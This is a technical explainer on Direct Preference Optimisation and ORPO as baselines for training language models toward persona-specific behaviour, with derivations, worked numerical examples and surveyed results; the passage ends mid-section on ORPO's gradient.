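# Direct Preference Optimisation and ORPO as baselines for persona-specific behaviour in language models

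## Preference pairs, reference models and persona-specific targets

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO, 2023) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimisation (ORPO, 2024) train a language model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Unlike earlier preference training, neither needs a separate model to score answers. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen earlier copy of itself, while ORPO drops the copy and adds a penalty to ordinary imitation training. Both came out of work on general helpfulness, meaning answers that most people would rate well. Researchers now also use them as baselines, or standard points of comparison, for the narrower task of producing the behaviour that a particular user, fictional character or personality profile calls for. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment and credits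 its simplicity and efficiency.

### Answers as log-probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of a whole answer as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens already written. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. Over hundreds of tokens such products become extremely small, so programs add logarithms instead. In this example, ln 0.5 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.1 = −3.91. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely answer. Papers on preference training call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

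An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it depends heavily on length. If every token has probability 0.5, a 20-token answer has a log-probability of about −14 and a 200-token answer about −139. Suppose two people ask a model why the sky is blue, and one wants two sentences while the other wants several paragraphs on the physics of scattering. Any method that serves both has to compare answers whose log-probabilities differ greatly for reasons unrelated to quality.

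The simplest way to change what a model writes is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given answers. Training maximises the sum of log P(next token | prompt, earlier tokens) over every token of every example (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). Training on two-sentence explanations, for example, makes short explanations more likely. But SFT raises the probability of whatever the dataset contains and has no way to mark an answer as bad. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on logged chatbot answers, some from older and weaker models. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality, fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

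### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected, which provides a contrast that SFT lacks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a fine-tuned model writes both answers and a human labeller picks one.

Labellers are not perfectly consistent, so the theory treats each choice as a matter of probability. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every answer a hidden numerical score, the reward r, and turns the difference between two rewards into a chance of being chosen:

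P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. If the short explanation has reward 3 for the concise user and the long one has reward 1, the difference of 2 gives 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88, so this user picks the short explanation about 88 times in 100. Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same 0.88, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 0.5.

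The rewards are unknown, so researchers look for those that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is 0.13 if that probability was 0.88, and 2.13 if it was 0.12, so confident mistakes dominate the training.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov and colleagues outline it, developers first run SFT on good examples, then fit a reward model to the preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added output for a single number. Finally, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards high-scoring answers.

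Without a constraint, that last phase tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only for text that resembles its training data, and a policy trained to maximise its scores can drift outside that range or collapse onto a few stock answers. RLHF therefore subtracts from the reward a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over answers the policy now produces. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero. A setting called beta multiplies the penalty, so a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference.

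The choice of beta matters more when a user's preference is further from the reference model's usual behaviour. Consider a toy case with only two answers, where the reference model gives the short one a probability of 0.1. Raising that to 0.9 produces a KL divergence of 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. With the concise user's reward gap of 2, the same change raises the average reward by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.18, well below the gain. At a beta of 1, the penalty exceeds the gain, and training would stop at a smaller shift. If the reference model had started at 0.5, reaching 0.9 would have produced a divergence of only 0.37.

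### When the same answer is both chosen and rejected

Work on general helpfulness assumes one reward for each prompt and answer. With a persona-specific target, the reward also depends on the user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes this reward as r(x, y, u), for prompt x, answer y and user u. The user who prefers detail has the opposite rewards in the example and picks the short explanation only 12 times in 100. Both users' preferences are valid, so the correct label for the pair depends on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) therefore stores each test item as a query, a user profile, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

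Answer length is a common test case in this literature. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defined six preferences as three opposed pairs, one of which contrasts concise answers with ones that include all the background information. GPT-4, rather than human labellers, judged each pair of answers by one stated preference at a time.

Users' preferences can vary with the prompt, so labels such as "concise" and "detailed" simplify them. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, point out that one student may want a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a computation. Their tutoring dataset has six teaching styles, including a concise cheat-sheet and a patient step-by-step coach. They fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores for every simulated student on every question. Most training experiments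 assume, more simply, that a persona has the same preference for all prompts.

### Three ways to arrange the training

Researchers can train one model per persona. They sort the preference pairs by user, so the concise user's pairs and the detailed user's pairs go into separate datasets. This removes the contradiction from the data but makes each dataset small. Xie and colleagues note that a single user's interactions are often too few to learn from, which is why many projects work with groups of similar users instead. Separate models also take more storage, since every persona needs its own weights.

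Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of that storage requirement. Hu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix W and add the product BA of two thin matrices, so training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the narrow dimension of B and A) of 16, that means 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted models would take up about 354 GB, against 35 TB for 100 full copies. Subtracting BA also restores the starting model exactly, which is convenient for methods such as DPO that need a frozen reference. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each, while training the added matrices at 16 bits. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits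 on one professional graphics card.

Another arrangement keeps a single model and writes the persona into the prompt. A description such as "This user wants short answers" precedes the question, so the two conflicting pairs now have different prompts and no longer contradict each other. One set of weights serves every user, including users whose descriptions never appeared in training if the training generalises. However, somebody must supply the description. Any trained persona model ought to beat the untrained model with the same description in its prompt, which is an easy control to run.

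Pooled training combines everyone's preference pairs in one dataset without recording who chose which response. The question about the sky then appears in one pair with the short answer marked as chosen and in another with it marked as rejected. Liu and colleagues warn that such data often make a model favour the majority's preferences and neglect everyone else's. General preference training ordinarily pools data this way, so pooling is the baseline that personalisation has to improve on. Jang and colleagues compared versions of all these arrangements in one study, using reinforcement learning. They also merged the weights of their separately trained policies to serve users with several preferences at once.

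### What makes a baseline fair

If a new personalisation method beats the untrained model in 70% of comparisons, the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as DPO's result on the same pairs. The comparison is fair when the methods share their data and starting model and have had comparable tuning. Results from different papers rarely meet that standard. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, observes that papers introducing new algorithms each use their own base models, datasets and tests. Li ran DPO, ORPO and many related methods in one codebase, with the same model family, data and learning-rate schedule, and changed only the loss function.

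"The same starting model" is ambiguous in a comparison of DPO and ORPO, because DPO normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT, whereas ORPO's own loss includes an SFT term. If both start from the base model, DPO lacks its usual preparation, but adding an SFT stage gives it more training than ORPO. Either choice is acceptable, but a paper has to state which one it uses.

Tuning raises a similar difficulty. Li used the same learning rate for every loss, which isolates the effect of the formula but may suit one formula better than another. The experiments in *Pre-DPO* (2025) instead included an extensive search over settings for every method, because preference training is sensitive to them. The search seems the better guide to what a practitioner would get, provided that the baseline is tuned as thoroughly as the new method, which it often is not. Dettmers and colleagues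 found that default settings left their fully fine-tuned baselines undertuned. In the SFT and reinforcement learning experiments of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary size, but its best learning rate was about ten times higher. Running one method with LoRA and another without it at the same learning rate therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage.

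Differences between methods can also arise by chance. In Li's tests on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8% over five runs each. This 4.1-point gap was not significant after Li corrected for the experiment's 19 comparisons. Persona studies that run each method once and find a gap of two or three points deserve similar caution.

### How researchers measure success

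Reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the trained model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The score usually measures change from a starting point. In *POPI* (2025), a pair counts as correct if the log-probability margin between the chosen and rejected answers is larger than it was in the base model. This takes little compute and needs no judge, but a model can reach high reward accuracy and still write much as it did before. Suppose the base model gives a long explanation a log-probability of −90 and a short one −30, and training for a user who prefers detail moves them to −80 and −32. The margin has improved from −60 to −48, so the pair counts as correct, although the short answer is still far more probable.

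Win rate is calculated from the text a model generates. A judge, now usually another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. For persona work, the judge's instructions include the user's profile. The opposing answer may come from the untrained model, a rival method or a stored set of human answers, and a win rate is meaningless unless the report says which. Jang and colleagues exclude ties by dividing wins by wins plus losses, so 30 wins, 20 losses and 350 ties would give a win rate of 60%.

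Two of the known biases in judge models bear directly on the concise user. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so careful researchers randomise it or run both orders. Length can also affect the verdict. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They got more representative win rates when they also asked it which summary was more concise.

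It is less clear how well model judges match people on personal taste. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. Puech and colleagues report 74% and 73% agreement with two individual raters, who agreed with each other only 69.6% of the time. A majority vote smooths out individual quirks, which may explain part of the difference. In both studies, though, the humans were guessing what a described user would like, so even perfect agreement would not show that the user was satisfied. In an older and more worrying case, Jang and colleagues compared a model trained on general preferences with an untrained model that had the user's preferences in its prompt. GPT-4 chose the prompted model 62% of the time, but human judges chose it only 47% of the time, so the two disagreed about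 which model was better.

Many studies use a questionnaire score for personality profiles. The model receives statements from a human personality test, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and rates its agreement from 1 to 5. Researchers average the ratings for each trait, after reversing the ratings of statements that express its opposite. The score records how the model describes itself, which may not match how it answers the question about the sky.

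The remaining measure is forgetting, the loss of knowledge or general good behaviour through further training. Researchers look for it by running general benchmarks before and after training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used six, including MMLU for factual knowledge, TruthfulQA for resistance to common misconceptions and HumanEval for programming. They found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. The fit was very close in a small image-classification experiment (R² = 0.96) and looser in language models (R² = 0.71). Their main comparison was between SFT and reinforcement learning, so applying the result to DPO and ORPO is an extrapolation. If it holds, a persona far from the model's usual behaviour requires a larger shift, which puts more of the model's other abilities at risk.

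## How Direct Preference Optimisation works

DPO aims for the same result as RLHF, using a single loss computed directly from preference pairs. This works because the KL penalty gives the RLHF problem a closed-form solution, which is a formula for the best policy under any reward. The same formula can be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues used the rearranged version to write the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the policy, so there is no reward model to train.

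### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a prompt x, RLHF seeks the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over answers y that the policy writes, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is itself an average, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Dividing everything by −beta therefore turns the task into minimising the average of

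log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y) / beta

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by e^(r(x, y)/beta). These products no longer sum to 1 over all answers, so the derivation divides them by their total, which is called the partition function, Z(x). The result is a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

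The quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy.

The toy case from the discussion of RLHF illustrates the formula. The reference model gives the short answer a probability of 0.1 and the long one 0.9, and the concise user's rewards are 3 for the short answer and 1 for the long one. At a beta of 1, the products are 0.1 × e^3 ≈ 2.01 and 0.9 × e^1 ≈ 2.45, so the best policy writes the short answer 45% of the time. This rises to 86% at a beta of 0.5 and practically 100% at 0.1.

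With real answers nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens alone. DPO avoids the sum by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = beta × log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + beta × log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt and is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Write y_w for the chosen answer (the winner), y_l for the rejected one and σ for the logistic function. The probability that the labeller picks y_w is then

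σ( beta × log[π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − beta × log[π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The last step puts the model in training in the place of π* and asks it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

−log σ( beta × log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − beta × log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each term of the form beta × log[π / π_ref] is an implicit reward. It is positive if the answer is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. Training requires four log-probabilities per pair. The two from the reference model never change, so a program can compute them once in advance. The policy generates no text during training.

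Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this rewriting loses no generality. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function equals some implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect preferences between answers. The proof assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over answers, which no real network can.

### The gradient and its per-example weight

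Training lowers the loss in small steps. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

beta × σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) × [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

The bracket contains the direction that raises the chosen answer's log-probability minus the direction that raises the rejected answer's. The factor in front, σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), weights each pair. It starts at 0.5 for every pair because the policy and reference are identical. The weight falls to 0.12 if the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the rejected answer still has the higher implicit reward.

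The weight proved essential. Unlikelihood training, a simpler method, raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l) without it, and on a summarisation task this produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a method without the weight can keep pushing rejected answers down at full strength indefinitely.

The reference model affects the update only through this weight, which shrinks as the policy improves on a pair relative to the reference. The gradient has no term that pulls the policy back when it drifts on answers outside the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the policy currently writes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) make the same distinction in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods. They say that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, so the policy can stray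 during training, and they consider this one reason DPO overfits more easily.

Beta sets how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers must change, relative to the reference model, before the gradient from that pair becomes small. An implicit reward margin of 2 requires a change of 20 at a beta of 0.1, but only 4 at a beta of 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

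The DPO paper recommends using the SFT model that generated the preference pairs as the reference, if that model is known. Otherwise, it recommends first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers alone and using that as the reference, so that the reference resembles whatever produced the data. This preparation matters for a persona because fine-tuning on a blunt user's chosen answers already makes the model blunter, and DPO then measures its own contribution from that new starting point.

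### A worked pair

Suppose this user asks why the sky is blue. The chosen answer is blunt and the rejected one is cheerful, and both have about the same number of tokens. The reference model, a typical chat model, gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −35 respectively, so the cheerful answer is e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely. The table shows this pair, with a beta of 0.1, at the start of training and under three policies that training might produce.

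| Policy's log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Weight | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −35 (start) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Rejected, 148 times |
| −38, −39 | 0.2, −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 | Chosen, 2.7 times |
| −43, −45 | −0.3, −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Chosen, 7.4 times |
| −39, −36 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Rejected, 20 times |

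The policy with log-probabilities of −38 for the chosen answer and −39 for the rejected one is what a developer hopes for. The chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The rejected answer's has fallen by 4, so its implicit reward is −0.4. The margin of 0.6 gives a loss of −log σ(0.6) = 0.44. The blunt answer is more likely than it was before training, and it is now more likely than the cheerful one.

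The loss is even lower, at 0.40, when the values are −43 and −45, but both answers are then less likely than before training. The blunt answer has a twentieth of its original probability. The loss still falls because the cheerful answer's probability has dropped further, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two. Since probabilities sum to 1, other answers must have gained what these two lost. They may be other blunt explanations of the sky, in which case the persona is fine, or they may be rude, wrong or garbled. The loss is the same in all these cases, so the only way to tell which has happened is to read the model's output.

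With log-probabilities of −39 and −36, the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, so the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy. The policy is still 20 times as likely to write the cheerful answer as the blunt one. Training has moved this model towards the persona, but not far enough for the user to notice.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues evaluated DPO on three text-generation tasks, comparing it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF.

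The most controlled task was sentiment. GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, had to continue the openings of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. It labelled six preference pairs for each of 25,000 openings and could also score new text, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each policy earned. They did 22 training runs across several methods, varying how strongly each run held the policy to its starting point, and plotted reward against KL divergence. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, outperforming even a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores. Both methods pursue the same objective, so the result suggests that DPO's simpler optimisation was more effective in this setting.

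For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used Reddit posts and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each generated summary with one written by a person. With the sampling temperature (the randomness of word choice) at zero, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's results fell sharply and DPO's fell much less. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO beat the human-written summary in 36% of cases and PPO in 26%. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned beta, so DPO's figures may be too low.

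The dialogue task used the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's chosen answers. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and letting a reward model pick the best, which takes far too much compute for ordinary use. The comparison with PPO is weaker on this task because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model. They treated the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO.

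These results made DPO a credible replacement for RLHF in 2023, but they are dated by current standards, as no model had more than 6 billion parameters. Each task also had a single target for all users: positive reviews, good summaries or helpful replies. The sentiment task comes closest to a persona because it requires a consistent tone, but a single classifier defined that tone for everybody.

### Why chosen answers lose probability

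Later researchers tracked the log-probabilities and found that the pattern at −43 and −45, known as likelihood displacement, is common. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) documents it in Pythia-410M, a very small model, trained on the Helpful and Harmless data. Chosen and rejected answers could both become less likely while the gap between them improved. Probability concentrated on outputs that were already likely, and it fell disproportionately steeply for answers that were unlikely to begin with. This steep fall is a problem for persona work, where the chosen answers are often ones that the starting model would seldom write.

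Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They consider a variant of the RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The same derivation applied to this variant yields exactly the DPO loss, so minimising that loss is compatible with both the intended objective and one that leaves nearly all possible text unpenalised. Under the variant, the best policy gives every answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That condition is very likely to hold when the dataset has two answers per prompt. In the worked pair, the blunt answer's log-probability would fall from −40 to −41 or lower.

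This explains why the loss permits displacement but does not predict how much a particular training run will produce. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists competing explanations, including the initial SFT model, limited model capacity and the concentration of probability on already favoured outputs. Several studies attribute displacement to pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers are similar, although they measure similarity in different ways. If those studies are right, some persona datasets are at particular risk. A blunt and a cheerful explanation of the sky may differ in only a few words, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

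The harm from making the preferred response less likely depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* notes that DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct and lowering their probability does more harm. A persona can usually be expressed in many ways. Hundreds of wordings would satisfy the blunt user, so the one labelled as preferred can become less likely without any loss to the user if other suitable wordings become more likely. Character work that depends on exact facts, such as the biography of a fictional person, is probably closer to the mathematics case.

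Pipano and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a different measure of drift. The effective beta for an answer then rises as that answer loses probability, which strengthens the restraint on drift. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their method reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

### What a low loss guarantees

The policy at −39 and −36 has the correct implicit ranking but still gives the rejected answer more probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out when this happens. They define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by a log-probability gap of c, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only if the loss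 for that pair is at or below −log σ(beta × c). For the worked pair, c is 5 and the threshold is 0.474. The losses of 0.44 and 0.40 are below the threshold, and the loss of 0.60 is above it.

The threshold drops quickly as the gap grows. In the earlier example of a user who prefers detail, the base model favoured the short explanation by a gap of 60. That puts the threshold at 0.0025, and ordinary training would stop long before reaching it. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless data. The loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. On another dataset, two publicly released 7-billion-parameter DPO models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, had a ranking accuracy of 42%, whereas perfect optimisation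 of the same objective would typically have given 99%.

Part of that 42% comes from length, because chosen answers tend to be longer. With length divided out, Zephyr scored 54% and Tulu 2 scored 53%, still little better than chance. The gap of 60 means that the model is unlikely to write that particular long explanation. The model could still write long answers most of the time while giving each one a tiny probability, because there are vastly more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one. Comparing two stored answers is therefore a poor guide to style for personas whose answers differ in length. It is more informative when the answers have similar lengths, as in the blunt and cheerful pair.

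A model can rank responses well without generating good text. Chen and colleagues tracked a DPO run in which ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model stayed close to the reference model. As it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in its original training.

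Perfect optimisation does not always make the chosen answer the more likely one either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the best policy's log-probability gap equals the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by beta. Suppose the blunt user's reward difference is 2. At a beta of 0.1, the worked pair's gap would move from −5 to −5 + 20 = 15, reversing the order. At 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the gap would reach only −5 + 4 = −1, leaving the cheerful answer 2.7 times as likely. The reversal requires a beta below 0.4. A persona that departs further from the model's habits needs a smaller beta or a reference model already closer to the persona.

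Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO matches RLHF only if the reference model is good enough for the best policy to favour the chosen answers. This seems to overstate the difference, because Z(x) cancels for any reward, whichever answer ends up ahead, and they acknowledge that RLHF's own best policy can also favour the rejected answer. Their account of training is more persuasive. Policies such as the one at −39 and −36 satisfy DPO's relative criterion, and the per-example weight shrinks as they approach the point where the ranking would flip. How much it shrinks depends on the reference model's gap between the two answers. At the flipping point, the weight is still 0.38 for the worked pair, so training can easily continue, but for a gap of 60 it is 0.0025 and progress practically stops. Their remedy adds a margin to the loss that requires the policy to rank the chosen answer first. On Arena-Hard,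 a test of general chat quality, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 28.9% with DPO to 32.6%.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026), Wills, Li and colleagues show how much accuracy a low loss guarantees. They define contextual preference accuracy, which is in effect reward accuracy over the whole population of possible comparisons. It measures how often the policy has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's, compared with the reference model. This accuracy is at most √2 × √(excess loss) below the best achievable value, where excess loss is the average loss minus its theoretical minimum. For example, the concise user picks the short answer 88% of the time, so the best achievable accuracy is 88% and the minimum loss is about 0.37. A policy with an average loss of 0.39 therefore has an accuracy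 of at least 68%.

The guarantee covers only the ratio between two answers. Wills and colleagues state that the preferred answer may still be the less likely of the two, that both may lose probability, and that a high score does not show that the generated text is better. Reward accuracy is therefore the right measure of whether training has met DPO's objective, but the persona has to be judged from generated answers.

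Wills and colleagues also analyse preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if a user picks answer A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each figure corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The model therefore predicts a difference of 2 between A and C, which means that the user would pick A over C 88% of the time. If the user does so only 73% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three figures, even though the order A, B, C is consistent. They prove that, under certain conditions, such mismatches impose a minimum excess loss that a larger network cannot remove.

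Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine the opposite case, in which the preferences do fit but the network is too limited. DPO then learns the closest reward the network can express, and closeness depends on how often each pair of answers occurs in the data. In their example, three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single adjustable number that can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the data compare the first answer with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best of the three, less likely. The average reward is then lower than before training, even with unlimited, error-free preference data.

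A one-parameter model is an extreme case and proves only that the failure is possible, but it suggests checking which comparisons dominate a persona dataset. If nearly all the blunt user's pairs contrast mildly cheerful answers with very cheerful ones, the data contain little direct evidence about blunt answers. Raheja and Pochhi describe a related theoretical result on coverage. To be sure of reaching the best policy, a method that learns from a fixed dataset needs data covering whatever any policy might produce, while reinforcement learning, which generates new answers during training, needs data covering only what the best policy would produce. This matters when the reference model supplied both answers in every pair. If it never writes the way the persona should, no pair contains an example of the target behaviour, and DPO can only favour the nearest answers in the data.

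## How Odds Ratio Preference Optimisation works

ORPO began with an observation about SFT. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the chosen answers in the Helpful and Harmless dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of both answers in each pair. Although the rejected answers were never training targets, their likelihood rose at about the same rate, and some ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

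Raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens at that position. But two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so what the model learns from one carries over to the other. If a developer trained a base model on the blunt user's explanations of the sky, cheerful explanations would probably become more likely too, since both are chat replies about scattered light.

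Hong and colleagues keep SFT and add a small penalty for the rejected answer, an idea they took from unlikelihood training. Liu and colleagues describe two other methods from about the time of DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, whose losses also combine a ranking term with an imitation term. RRHF and ORPO both use length-averaged log-probabilities, but ORPO differs from the other two methods by comparing odds.

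### The loss

ORPO first averages an answer's log-probability over its m tokens:

log P(y | x) = (1/m) × sum of log P(next token | prompt, earlier tokens)

P is therefore the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02 but a P of 0.27. Averaging removes the direct effect of length, so a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer both have a P of 0.5 if every token has probability 0.5.

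The odds of an answer and the odds ratio of a pair are

odds(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

OR = odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)

and the full loss for one pair is

L = −log P(y_w | x) + lambda × [ −log σ(log OR) ]

The first term of the ORPO loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second is the odds-ratio penalty, which falls as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. Lambda sets the weight of the penalty.

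Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times as likely to write the answer as not to write it. That would be true if P were the probability of the whole answer, but P is an average over the answer's tokens. A 50-token answer with a P of 0.45 has a probability of about 10^−17. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that this normalised quantity is not strictly a probability. It is safer to read the odds as a score for how predictable the answer's tokens are to the model.

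### Is ORPO a variant of DPO?

Calling ORPO a DPO variant is misleading, because ORPO does not come from the KL-constrained objective behind DPO. Its loss contains no reference model and therefore no implicit reward. Many papers treat it as a variant, and Li includes it in a list of 20 DPO variants. Raheja and Pochhi classify it separately, with the odds ratio as its model of preference and the SFT term as part of its regularisation.

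In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) later found a family of objectives that includes DPO and a close relative of ORPO. They repeat the DPO derivation but replace the KL penalty with a more general measure of distance, the Bregman divergence. One choice of divergence gives DPO. To get the relative of ORPO, they choose another divergence, make the reference model uniform so that its terms cancel, and add an SFT term by hand. A uniform reference assigns every answer the same probability, so it doesn't hold the policy to any particular starting behaviour. The resulting formula differs from ORPO because it uses the full probability of a sequence, without averaging over tokens.

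Because ORPO has no reference model, its loss measures the policy's preference directly. The DPO margin is zero for every pair at the start of training, whatever the model prefers. ORPO's log odds ratio reflects the model's preference from the start, and it is positive only if the chosen answer has the higher average log-probability. A penalty below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 therefore means that the policy ranks the pair correctly, after allowing for length. A low DPO loss does not guarantee this unless it is below the threshold that Chen and colleagues derived.

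### A worked pair

Suppose the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one −1.2. The values of P are then e^−0.8 = 0.449 and e^−1.2 = 0.301, which give odds of 0.816 and 0.431. The odds ratio is 1.89 and its logarithm is 0.64, so the penalty is −log σ(0.64) = 0.42. At a lambda of 0.1, the total loss is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.84, of which the penalty contributes only 0.04.

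A small share of the loss could still have a large effect on training, so the gradient is more informative. For the penalty it is

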